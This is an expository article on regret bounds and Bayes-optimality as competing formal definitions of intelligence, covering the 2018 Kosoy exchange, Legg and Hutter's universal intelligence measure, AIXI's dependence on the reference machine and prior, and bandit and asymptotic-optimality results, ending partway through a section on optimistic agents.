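# Regret Bounds and Bayes-Optimality as Definitions of Intelligence

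## Two ways to score an agent that does not know its environment

Regret bounds and Bayes-optimality are two mathematical standards for judging an agent that does not know its environment beforehand. The agent can be an animal, a person or a computer program, as long as it takes actions, receives observations and rewards in return, and does better the more reward it collects. An agent is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest possible weighted average of results across many possible environments. A regret bound requires the agent to come within a stated distance of the best possible performance in each environment in a stated range. Researchers in agent foundations, the field that studies goal-directed agents in the abstract, have proposed each standard as a definition of intelligence.

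Vanessa Kosoy and a commenter, very probably the researcher Jessica Taylor, disagreed over the two proposals in 2018, under a post outlining Kosoy's research agenda. Kosoy is a mathematician who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), and her agenda is based on learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can learn and from how much experience. In the post, she used "intelligence" to mean an agent's ability to choose in ways that promote its goals in an environment it does not fully know, and she expected some suitable regret bound to become the rigorous definition. Both accepted that no agent can do well in every conceivable environment. Kosoy therefore wanted to find the right restriction on environments, while the commenter preferred to give up guarantees such as regret bounds and maximise expected utility under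 a fixed prior (a fixed set of weights on the possible environments).

The commenter's model was AIXI, a theoretical agent. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) credits its definition to Marcus Hutter's work of 2000 and 2005. AIXI relies on a universal prior, which gives some weight to every computable environment and more weight to simpler ones.

Kosoy thought this was the wrong approach for two reasons. First, she believed, though she had no proof, that a feasible algorithm can approach Bayes-optimality only for certain classes of environments. Second, she thought it would be much easier to explain why intelligent agents outcompete agents that run on instinct, and how evolution could produce general intelligence in a rather restricted environment, if intelligence is effective "in all or most environments" than if it is only good on average over some very broad collection.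 The commenter did not see why, arguing that an animal whose prior happens to suit our world will do well here, however it would do elsewhere. Kosoy replied that a definition does not fully capture intelligence if it leaves the agent's success in the actual world to coincidence.

Kosoy and the commenter disagreed partly because Kosoy wanted to define intelligence, while the commenter wanted to know which algorithm to trust with big decisions in our universe. The commenter expected learning theory to provide at most some intuition about which prior to use. Kosoy added that even if the definition did not include regret bounds, they would still be useful for guaranteeing that an AI system acquires human knowledge and values.

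### The definitions

The definitions below follow *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an explainer on learning theory and on a later theory of Kosoy's. The explainer uses losses, which the agent tries to minimize. This section uses rewards instead, so the signs are reversed.

An *environment*, written μ, is a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward after any history of actions and observations. A *policy*, written π, is a rule giving the agent's next action, or a probability for each action, after any history. The *value* of a policy in an environment is the reward it can expect to collect there, with later rewards counting for less:

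V(π, μ) = (1 − γ) · E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂, … are the rewards at successive steps, each between 0 and 1, and E is the expected value when π acts in μ. The *discount factor* γ is less than 1. The factor (1 − γ) rescales the sum so that an agent with a reward of 1 at every step has a value of exactly 1. Rewards need an upper limit because the expected total could otherwise be infinite, which would make comparisons impossible.

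The discount factor γ determines how far ahead the agent has reason to look. This effective horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. At γ = 0.99 it is a hundred steps, and the first ten steps account for about 9.6 percent of the attainable value. At γ = 0.999 they account for about 1 percent. An agent with a long horizon can therefore spend some time learning which environment it is in while losing little value, provided that nothing it does while learning causes lasting damage.

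A *hypothesis class*, written H, is the set of environments that the agent, or the guarantee, takes into account. A *prior* gives each environment in H a weight w(μ), and the weights sum to at most one. *Regret* is what the agent loses by not knowing the environment:

R(π, μ) = B(μ) − V(π, μ)

B(μ) is the highest value V(ρ, μ) that any policy ρ can attain in μ. Regret compares the agent with a policy that knows the environment but not how chance events will turn out. Suppose a slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 on each pull, and the agent can do nothing better than pull it. Even a player who knows the odds can expect no more than 0.6 per pull, so an agent that always pulls the lever has zero regret, although about 40% of its pulls pay nothing.

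*Bayesian regret* is the average of the regrets under the prior:

BR(π) = Σ w(μ) · R(π, μ) = Σ w(μ) · B(μ) − Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ)

The sums run over all environments in H. Since the agent's policy does not appear in the sum of the B(μ) terms, the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret is also the one with the highest average value. Such a policy is *Bayes-optimal*. A *frequentist guarantee* has a different form:

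R(π, μ) ≤ ε for every μ in H

This formula has no w. The bound ε usually depends on the discount factor and the size of the class, but it has to hold in each environment individually.

Here "Bayesian" and "frequentist" describe only how the score treats the agent's ignorance of its environment, whereas in statistics they name two schools with different views of what a probability is. A Bayesian score averages over the possible environments, while a frequentist guarantee must hold in each one. Both average over chance events inside an environment, such as the payouts of the slot machine. Neither term describes how the agent works internally. For example, the learning algorithm posterior sampling keeps Bayesian beliefs, draws one environment at random from them and follows the best policy for that environment, and learning theorists prove frequentist guarantees for algorithms of this type.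 Kosoy made the same distinction in the exchange when she used "learning" to mean only that the environment is unknown at the start, whatever the algorithm does internally.

### Three environments and two policies

A small example can be used to compare the two scores. An agent may be in any of three environments, with prior weights of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The best attainable value in each is 1. Policy P is specialized for the most likely environment, and policy Q does fairly well in all three.

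| Environment | Prior weight | Value of P | Value of Q | Regret of P | Regret of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Worst case | | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

P's average value is 0.90 × 1.0 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.91, against 0.90 for Q, so P is more intelligent if intelligence is average performance. Q does better on worst regret, with 0.1 against 0.9. Choosing between them at random does not help. An agent that follows P with probability p, and Q otherwise, has an average value of 0.90 + 0.01p and a worst regret of 0.1 + 0.8p, so any gain in average value comes with an increase in worst regret eighty times as large.

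P's lead is also sensitive to small changes in the prior. If environment A has weight w, P's average is 0.1 + 0.9w, which exceeds 0.9 only when w is above 8/9 (about 0.889). If the weight of A drops from 0.90 to 0.88, Q does better on both scores, even though the policies and environments are the same. Q's worst regret is 0.1 under every prior, and this independence from the prior is the main attraction of a frequentist guarantee.

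The average depends heavily on the choice of prior, but one can also start with an algorithm and look for a prior under which it does well. According to a comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a commentary on her agenda, any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit under some natural prior. The comment extends this claim to deep learning systems, though nobody can yet describe the prior for them. In the example, whether P or Q does better depends on the prior, so each is favoured by some prior. Without an independent test of which priors are natural, the condition would exclude very little.

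Regret also has a weakness, which Kosoy acknowledged in the exchange when she discussed irreversible mistakes. It depends on which uncertainty we attribute to the agent's ignorance and which to chance in the world. Suppose we treat A, B and C as a single environment that begins with a lottery among them, at odds of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and that no policy achieves more than P's 0.91 in it. P's regret is then zero. The agent has the same experiences with the same probabilities as before, but the regret of 0.9 has disappeared because a policy that knows this environment knows the lottery's odds but not its outcome. P's average value is 0.91 under either description, so unlike a regret bound, it does not depend on what we count as a separate environment.

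### What "almost all environments" can mean

Kosoy wrote of "all or most" environments, and the commenter replied with "almost all". Neither phrase has a definite meaning until someone says how to count environments, and different ways of counting lead to quite different claims.

The simplest claim is that the agent does well in every environment in a stated class. This claim uses no weights. Q satisfies it for the class of A, B and C, with a regret of at most 0.1. But the guarantee depends on which environments the class includes. If we add a fourth environment in which Q gets 0.2 out of a possible 1, the regret bound rises from 0.1 to 0.8, however far-fetched that environment is. The class also can't include every computable environment, since no policy can keep its regret low in all of them. Anyone who states such a guarantee has therefore judged which environments matter, even if only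 by including some and excluding others.

A looser claim would allow exceptions, as long as their total prior weight is small. P's regret exceeds one half in B and C, which together have a weight of 0.10, so P does well in "most" environments by this measure. If the weights are reversed, with 0.01 on A, 0.09 on B and 0.90 on C, P fails on 99 percent of the weight. The claim that P does well in most environments is then false, although only the prior has changed.

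Counting every environment equally, by which P fails in two out of three, does not avoid the prior, because equal weights are a prior too. For an infinite class, equal weights are also impossible, because infinitely many equal positive weights cannot sum to one or less. One could instead list the environments and take the proportion of successes among the first thousand, the first million and so on, but that proportion depends on the order of the list. A criterion that allows exceptions of small weight therefore already relies on a prior. Allowing such exceptions also brings the two sides of the 2018 exchange close together. An agent with low Bayesian regret does well in most environments, as measured by weight, because large regrets can have only a small share of the weight if the average is low.

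One can also claim that an agent succeeds in every environment in the class once the horizon is long enough. A class is *learnable* if some family of policies has regret that goes to zero in each environment as the discount factor γ approaches one. This definition doesn't use a prior either, and it takes the limit separately in each environment. Suppose the class has one environment for each positive integer k, which gives no reward until the agent types k on a keypad, and a reward of 1 at every step after that. Each attempt takes one step. An agent that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually succeeds in every environment, and its regret in environment k is γ − γᵏ, which goes to zero for every k as γ approaches one.

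At any fixed γ, however, the agent does badly in all but finitely many of the environments. With γ = 0.99, the regret is about 0.09 in environment 10 and about 0.99 in environment 1,000. Raising γ to 0.9999 reduces the regret in environment 1,000 to about 0.10, but in environment 100,000 it is still close to 1. To call these failures negligible at γ = 0.99, one has to reintroduce weights on the environments. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the environments with a regret above 0.1 have about 1/2,000 of the total weight, but a prior that starts at environment 1,000 would put all of its weight on failures.

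Kosoy's position in the exchange was closest to this long-horizon claim, for a class narrowed by some assumption about the world. She took the limit as the discount factor approaches 1, not as time goes to infinity. An agent that wastes its first million steps and then acts perfectly passes a test of eventual behaviour, but at γ = 0.99 it has lost practically all the attainable value. She also regarded the limit as a first approximation, much as computer scientists first study how an algorithm's running time grows with input size, although the inputs they care about are finite. An agent with a given finite horizon should ultimately be judged by the size of its regret at that horizon.

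## Intelligence as average performance under a universal prior

The commenter in the 2018 exchange could draw on a complete definition of intelligence as average performance. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) reviewed informal definitions by psychologists and other experts and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then defined each part of this phrase mathematically, producing a formula that assigns a single number to any agent, whether a fly, a chess computer or a person.

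### Building the measure

Goals enter the formula through rewards. The rewards come from the environment, so a description of an environment already includes the goal. A chess environment, for example, pays out when the agent wins. Legg and Hutter did not want to fix a discount factor, because any fixed factor sets a horizon, and a horizon of five moves is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They instead admitted only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The value of a policy is then simply its expected total reward:

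V(π, μ) = E[ r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ] ≤ 1

Legg and Hutter took the "wide range" to be every *computable* environment, meaning every environment for which some program can calculate the probability of the next observation and reward. Such an environment can still involve chance. For example, a very short program can assign a probability of one half to each side of a fair coin, even though no program can predict the flips. Legg and Hutter left out all other environments because no computer could run a test in them and most would have little structure for an agent to learn.

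An infinite class of environments cannot have equal weights, so Legg and Hutter needed a reason to give some environments more weight than others. They used Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the rule 2k, which gives 10 next, but they also fit 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, which gives 58. Examiners accept 10 because its rule is simpler.

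To measure simplicity, Legg and Hutter used *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while irregular strings of that length usually have no description much shorter than themselves. A program's length depends on the programming language, so the definition also requires a *reference machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for this machine that describes the environment μ.

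Each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, which is 2^(−K(μ)). An environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. On the reference machine, no valid program is the beginning of another, and this rule keeps the sum of the weights at or below one. The weights are therefore a universal prior, and an agent's *universal intelligence* is its average value under that prior:

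Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which can differ greatly from its difficulty. An environment with a very long description may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter chose complexity because they wanted to reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor, even if it sometimes leads to failure. In their example, a questioner points to one ten-dollar note after another and asks "Yes or No?". The player keeps each note only if she answers yes. She soon learns to do so, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who answers yes. A dim player who has missed the pattern might answer no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the more intelligent answer, given what the player knows. A regret bound that covered this game would have to count the full loss from answering yes.

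### Why AIXI has the highest score

Legg and Hutter compared the formula with common sense by ranking a few simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it can only play chess, which has a small weight. An agent does better if it keeps a table of which action has brought the best rewards after each observation. But it cannot exploit an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, because its table does not record its previous action. Keeping a longer record solves that problem, and planning two steps ahead solves others. In one environment, the agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and get a larger one on the way down. Over the first two steps, resting brings about 0.05, while climbing and then sliding brings 0.25.

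AIXI has the highest score by construction. Υ(π) is the agent's expected reward in a lottery that selects each environment μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)) and places the agent in it without revealing which one it is. Any leftover probability gives no reward. AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this expected reward. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that gave that observation high probability. It then considers every possible future course of events and takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is thus Bayes-optimal under the universal prior. Its top score is not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence, particularly as Legg and Hutter derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations.

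Legg and Hutter gave other reasons for their definition. Υ is an absolute number, so it allows direct comparison between very different agents, whereas an IQ score only places a person relative to a group. Υ also does not rely on human language, senses or culture. Finally, a high score implies good performance in most simple environments and many complex ones, so a machine with such a score would be powerful even if we didn't call it intelligent.

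Legg and Hutter accepted that the formula is not a practical test. No program can compute K for every environment, so testers could only estimate an agent's score from a sample of environments. The formula also puts no limit on computing resources, so it doesn't address Kosoy's question of what a feasible algorithm can achieve. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

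### A finite set of environments decides the score

Hibbard (2008) pointed out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that a finite number of environments determine nearly all of any agent's score, even though the sum runs over infinitely many. The weights add up to at most one, so for any small number ε, some finite set of environments has all but ε of the total weight. No agent can collect more than 1 in any environment, so the rest can add at most ε to its score. If the weights were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the first ten environments would determine all but about a thousandth of the score. Some finite set determines nearly all of the score under every prior on an infinite class, whichever reference machine we choose.

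Hibbard concluded that a few lucky early actions in simple environments can count for more than good decisions in very difficult ones. He also questioned the appeal to Occam's razor, which favours short programs as answers. In this measure the programs serve as questions, and longer ones are harder and arguably deserve more weight. In an infinite class of environments, however, the weights must eventually fall towards zero. Legg and Hutter also have a partial answer, since an agent benefits from preferring simple hypotheses only if simple environments carry substantial weight.

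A policy can also get nearly the highest score without being able to learn indefinitely, as Jan Leike and Hutter show for discounted rewards in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Suppose an agent follows a table of what AIXI would do after every possible history of the first k steps, then repeats one fixed action forever. With a discount factor γ, its score is at most γᵏ below AIXI's. At γ = 0.99, a table for 459 steps brings it within 0.01 of the maximum. Nobody could build this table, which would have about 10¹³⁸ entries even with only two possible observations per step. But the table exists mathematically, so Υ, at a fixed discount factor, hardly distinguishes between an agent that goes on learning and one that stops after 459 steps.

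### The choice of reference machine

The weights, and so every agent's score, depend on the reference machine. Mathematicians can often ignore this dependence because of the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so changing the machine changes an object's complexity by at most a constant c, which is the same for all objects. Legg and Hutter expected c to be small for reasonable machines.

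A change of c bits in complexity, however, can multiply or divide a weight by 2^c. Suppose environment X has a complexity of 3 bits and environment Y has a complexity of 5. Agent A gets 1 in X and 0 in Y, and agent B gets 0 in X and 1 in Y. If we ignore all other environments, A scores 1/8 and B scores 1/32. On a second machine, X might take 5 bits and Y might take 3, which would reverse the agents' ranking even though each complexity changed by only 2 bits. With a constant of 20 bits, each weight could change by a factor of about a million.

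The constant does little harm when an agent only has to predict. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced a universal prior for predicting sequences, and with it the number of wrong predictions on a computable, deterministic sequence is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore adds only a limited number of mistakes, even on an infinite sequence. The next symbol appears whatever the agent guessed, so experience eventually corrects bad initial weights. But an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior discourages an action strongly enough, the agent may never collect the evidence that would correct the prior.

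Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Hibbard showed how large the effect can be when the choice of machine is unrestricted. Given any environment, such as a chess environment, and an ordinary reference machine, we can build a new machine that runs the chess environment on the one-bit program "1" and runs each of the old machine's programs when it is preceded by eleven zeros. Chess now has a weight of 1/2, and all other environments together have a weight of less than 1/1,000. An agent's score is therefore half its value at chess, plus less than 1/1,000. If Deep Blue wins every game in this environment, it gets almost the highest possible score, even though the new machine is universal and adds only eleven bits to each old program.

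The same construction can make AIXI score lower than another agent. Hibbard considered an environment that contains a list of everything AIXI might do in its first n steps. The environment gives AIXI no reward during those steps and gives a rival a reward of 1 at each of them. If early rewards count for most of the value and the new machine gives this environment half the weight, the rival can outscore AIXI. AIXI is guaranteed the top score only when it and the measure use the same machine, and here they use different ones.

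### Dogmatic priors and Bayesian paranoia

Leike and Hutter went further and showed that a universal prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Take a slot machine with two levers, A and B, and the policy π of always pulling A. Their proof constructs an environment ν that behaves exactly like the ordinary universal lottery, which they call ξ, as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν pays nothing forever, an outcome they call hell. The new prior mixes the two:

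ξ′ = ½ ν + (ε/2) ξ

Every computable environment still has some weight through ξ, so the new prior is universal. But while the agent pulls A, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so its experience can't change the odds between them. With ε = 0.01, the agent remains about 99 percent sure that it is in ν. Deviating would bring a reward only if ν were false, so the agent expects at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099, from it. AIXI therefore keeps pulling A as long as ξ predicts a value above 0.01 for A. If lever A gives an average reward of 0.05 per pull and lever B gives 0.95, the agent gets 0.05, and its regret is 0.90.

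Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*. It can also keep an agent in any loop of behaviour that brings some reward, or make it predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. The agent's beliefs about the value of its own policy still converge to the truth, but it never learns how much reward other policies would have brought.

Kosoy calls this kind of problem "Bayesian paranoia", and her example is an agent that never lifts its left arm. Suppose the agent gets 0.5 in either world if it keeps the arm down. Lifting the arm would get it 0.9 in an ordinary world but 0 forever in a hostile one. If the agent gives each world a weight of one half, lifting the arm has an expected value of 0.45, so it is Bayes-optimal to keep the arm down. This policy has a regret of 0 in the hostile world and 0.4 in the ordinary one, for a Bayesian regret of 0.2.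 Lifting the arm would have a Bayesian regret of 0.25. Both worlds look the same while the arm is down, so the agent will still give the hostile world a weight of one half however long it lives in the ordinary one.

Leike and Hutter showed that, for any reference machine, a dogmatic prior can bring AIXI's Legg–Hutter score on that machine arbitrarily close to the minimum. They used a universal prior that is dogmatic for a policy that avoids rewards. Changing the measure's prior instead of AIXI's can also lower AIXI's score. Suppose an environment gives reward 0 forever after the first action AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever after any other first action. If this environment has 99.9 percent of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.999. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the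 maximum under some universal prior.

If rewards count only for a fixed number of steps m, a universal prior can make all policies equally good. Leike and Hutter built a machine that uses the first m bits of each program as a code to scramble the agent's actions. Every code has the same weight, so the observations and rewards don't depend on what the agent does.

AIXI had another claim to optimality, which did not depend on the choice of prior. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy has it in the class of all computable environments. If another policy acts differently from a given policy after some history, one can construct an environment that reproduces this history, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent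 acts as the given policy would and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse there, so it cannot be at least as good in every environment. Pareto optimality therefore does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy, and Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no remaining optimality result that was both nontrivial and independent of the choice of machine. Earlier work had shown that AIXI does not become optimal in the long run in every computable environment.

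### Better machines and subjective priors

Leike and Hutter agree with the objection that these machines are unnatural, but it is hard to say what a natural machine is. Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they can simulate one another, but the stable distribution this requires does not exist. Another idea is to require short translation programs between the chosen machine and some standard machine. For the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, translation in one direction takes only 7 bits. In the other direction, the length depends mainly on the standard machine and on the policy that the prior protects, and "do nothing" has a very short description. A limit on translation length would therefore have to be very strict to exclude these machines, and someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

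Hibbard preferred to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, and to set a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from dominating the score. The maximum makes the class finite, so complex environments can even have more weight than simple ones. Hibbard thought we could not avoid favouring some environments. He considered environments that have a finite number of states and never repeat one, as he thought was true of the physical universe. If all such environments of the same size have equal weight, every agent has the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. This is because for each environment that gives a reward of 1 at a certain point, there is another that is identical except that it gives 0 there, so the agent cannot use experience to predict what comes next.

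A useful measure must therefore favour environments in which the past helps predict the future. Hibbard chose numerical programs because they make the environments more like our physical world. This is sensible, but it gives up part of Legg and Hutter's aim of a measure based on computation in general and free of any particular point of view.

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggested a more abstract restriction. They allowed negative rewards, or punishments, and required the machine to give each environment the same complexity as its mirror image, in which every reward becomes a punishment of the same size and vice versa. Any reference machine can be made to meet this requirement by adding one bit to the start of each program to specify whether to reverse the rewards. An agent that ignores rewards then loses in the mirror image whatever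 it gains in the original environment, so it scores exactly zero, and doing nothing can no longer earn a high score.

This restriction excludes some absurd results, but a few environments can still dominate the measure. If we add the extra bit to Hibbard's chess machine, ordinary chess has a weight of 1/4, and so does a mirror-image game that punishes the agent for winning. Together these two games determine almost the whole score. Deep Blue would now score zero if it plays the same moves whatever its rewards. An agent that could learn to win one game and lose the other would score very well, even if it could do nothing else.

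One can also accept that the score depends on the prior. A prior represents someone's beliefs, and an agent that is almost certain of hell is right, by its own beliefs, to avoid it. On this view, Leike and Hutter's theorems show that strange beliefs lead to strange behaviour, which is no objection to maximising expected utility under beliefs we consider reasonable. The commenter in the 2018 exchange could therefore reject a dogmatic prior. Alexander and Hutter likewise suggest that dependence on the machine could be an advantage, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, for example, one could choose a machine on which chess environments are easiest to program.

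This reply works better for decisions than for a definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter claimed that their measure does not depend on any subjective criteria, which would be false if the prior were subjective. Two people with different priors could disagree about which of two agents is more intelligent without either making a mistake. Kosoy's objection about coincidence also remains, unless something like evolution explains why the prior suits the world.

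## Intelligence as low regret in each environment

A regret bound does not weight environments, so it does not depend on the choice of reference machine. But it is hard to prove that an agent meets the bound in every environment of a class. The simplest proofs concern *bandits*, which are slot machines with several arms. Each pull of an arm pays out at random, and no pull changes what the arms will pay later.

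### A guarantee for a two-armed bandit

Suppose each pull gives a reward of either 1 or 0. One arm gives 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5, but the agent does not know which is which. The class therefore has two environments, with the better arm on the left in the first and on the right in the second. Over 100,000 rounds, without discounting, an agent that always pulls the left arm has no regret in the first environment and a regret of 10,000 in the second.

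A more careful agent tries each arm 1,000 times and keeps the arm with the higher average payout for the remaining 98,000 rounds. Each of the 1,000 trial pulls of the worse arm loses 0.1 on average, for a total of 100. If the agent then keeps the wrong arm, it loses another 9,800. A guarantee therefore requires a limit on the probability of keeping the wrong arm.

*Hoeffding's inequality* provides one. It applies to a sum of independent random quantities, each of which lies in an interval of known width. If the widths are c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, the probability that the sum falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most

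exp( −2t² / (c₁² + c₂² + c₃² + … ) )

Here the sum is the better arm's average payout minus the worse arm's. It has 2,000 terms, one per pull, and each has a width of 1/1,000, so the squared widths add up to 0.002. The expected value is 0.1. The agent can choose wrongly only if the difference is zero or less, which means a shortfall of at least 0.1:

P(wrong choice) ≤ exp( −2 × 0.1² / 0.002 ) = exp(−10) ≈ 0.000045

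The expected loss after the trial is therefore at most 9,800 × 0.000045, or about 0.4. Total regret is at most about 100.4, or 0.001 per round. The calculation doesn't depend on which arm is better, so the bound holds in both environments. It also holds for any other pair of arms whose probabilities differ by 0.1.

If the designer does not know the gap between the arms, the same agent has a weaker guarantee. Writing Δ for the gap, the bound becomes

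Regret ≤ 1,000Δ + 98,000Δ · exp(−1,000Δ²)

With a gap of 0.5, the bound is 500, because the agent keeps pulling an obviously bad arm until the trial ends. With a gap of 0.001, it is below 100, because the choice of arm hardly matters. The bound is highest at a gap of about 0.02, where 1,000 tries often fail to identify the better arm and choosing the wrong one still adds substantial regret. It is then about 1,350, or 0.0135 per round. This is the best guarantee the designer can get from this calculation without knowing the gap.

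An agent can do better by letting the payouts determine the length of the trial. Suppose it alternates between the arms until their average payouts, after m tries of each, differ by more than √(2 ln N / m), where N is the total number of rounds. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that it ever settles on the worse arm is at most 1/(2N), or one in 200,000. With a gap of 0.5, the agent typically stops after about 90 tries of each arm and loses about 46. With a gap of 0.1, it needs roughly 2,300 tries of each and loses about 230, more than twice as much as the agent whose trial length suited that gap. With a gap of 0.01, it usually alternates to the end without settling and loses 500.

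### Learnability

The same reasoning shows that the class of all such two-armed bandits is learnable, meaning that regret goes to zero in each one as γ approaches one. The policy may change with γ, so an agent with a longer horizon can run a longer trial. Suppose the agent tries each arm (1 − γ)^(−2/3) times, rounded to a whole number. The trial accounts for at most about 2(1 − γ)^(1/3) of the value, and the risk of a wrong choice adds at most about 0.43(1 − γ)^(1/3) to the regret, whatever the gap. At γ = 0.999, the agent tries each arm 100 times and its regret is at most about 0.24. At γ = 0.999999, it tries each arm 10,000 times and the bound falls to about 0.024.

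Much of the literature on general environments uses a different limit. It keeps γ fixed, lets the agent's age t increase, and compares the agent's expected value from step t onwards with the best value still attainable. Kosoy rejected this limit in the 2018 exchange because it leaves out earlier losses.

Neither standard implies the other. An agent that destroys all its prospects on the first step passes the test of eventual behaviour, because no policy could do better afterwards, but its regret may be close to 1. The bandit agent with a trial of 1,000 pulls per arm has very low regret over a long horizon, but it fails a strict test of eventual behaviour because it has a small probability, at most one in 22,000, of keeping the wrong arm forever.

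### Optimality in the long run

A bandit is a very simple environment. In a general environment, the next reward can depend on everything the agent has done so far, and the agent may need a long, exact sequence of actions to discover anything useful. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, asked whether any agent could eventually do well in every deterministic computable environment. They defined two standards, both for a fixed discount function:

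- A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment of the class, the difference between the best attainable value from step t and the policy's own value from step t goes to zero.
- A policy is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of these differences over the first n steps goes to zero as n increases.

The weak standard allows the agent to make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

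Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets the strong standard for this class if the discount function is computable. Their proof uses an environment μ with two actions, up, which always gives a reward of 1/2, and down, which always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing down many times in a row, since each long run would substantially reduce its value. With γ = 0.99, for instance, there must be a time T after which it never chooses down 29 times in a row.

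The proof then uses a second environment, ν, which is identical to μ until T. After T, 29 consecutive choices of down unlock a reward of 1 for each further choice of down. The policy behaves in ν exactly as it did in μ, so it never finds this reward and gets at most 1/2. A policy that always chose down would get about 0.75. The shortfall of about a quarter never disappears. Avoiding it would require occasional long experiments, which the strong standard rules out in μ.

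The weak standard permits such experiments. For geometric discounting, in which each reward counts γ times as much as the one before, Lattimore and Hutter describe a policy that meets the standard with probability 1 in every deterministic computable environment. The agent keeps a list of all these environments and normally acts optimally for the first one that agrees with its experience. At step t, it also starts a burst of log t random actions with probability 1/t. The bursts eventually become long enough to reveal any mistake that matters within the agent's horizon, but they become so rare that their share of the agent's time goes to zero.

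This result doesn't guarantee any particular speed. In the example above, the agent has to choose down 29 times in a row. With natural logarithms, bursts become long enough for that only after more than a trillion steps. Even then, the chance that a burst's first 29 random choices are all down is about one in 540 million.

Lattimore and Hutter also found that no computable deterministic policy can meet the weak standard, whatever the discount function, because a computable environment can simulate the policy and give a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. Under some far-sighted discount functions, no policy can meet the standard, computable or not. In their example, the reward at step k has a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)). Half of the remaining value at step t then lies beyond step 2t, so an agent that is a million steps old looks about a million steps ahead. To discover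 everything relevant, it would have to keep running experiments about as long as its whole past, which would take up a substantial share of its life.

### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments. As Lattimore and Hutter report, Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. He showed that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be weakly asymptotically optimal in this class, because such an agent eventually stops exploring.

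For example, suppose that a Bayes-optimal agent with γ = 0.99 considers only μ and ν, and that ν's unlocking rule is already in force. Choosing up forever is worth 0.5. Choosing down until the rule has either worked or failed is worth about 0.75 in ν and about 0.37 in μ. If the agent gives ν a probability below 0.34, choosing up has the higher expected value. Up gives a reward of 1/2 in both environments, so the agent's beliefs stay the same and it chooses up at every step. If the true environment is ν, the agent loses a quarter of the possible value forever.

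The agent made no mistake under its prior. If it gives ν a probability of 0.3, its Bayesian regret is about 0.07 if it never tries and would be about 0.09 if it tried. A Bayes-optimal agent explores only when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the expected loss from exploring, while an agent with a guarantee for each environment has to check even possibilities it considers unlikely. The dogmatic priors described earlier were designed to exploit the same weakness. Orseau's theorem is more general because it applies to every fixed prior on the class, however natural.

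### Optimistic agents

Optimism is one way to make an agent check unlikely possibilities. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) defines an optimistic agent for any finite class of deterministic environments. Among the environments that agree with its experience, the agent picks the one with the highest attainable value and follows the best policy for it. If an observation or reward contradicts that environment, the agent discards it and picks again.

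In the example, the optimist tries down regardless of how probable ν is, because it could get about 0.75 in ν but only 0.5 in μ. If ν is true, it collects the large reward and has no regret. If μ is true, the thirtieth choice of down gives a reward of 0 instead of the 1 that ν predicts, and the agent returns to up permanently, with a regret of about 0.13.

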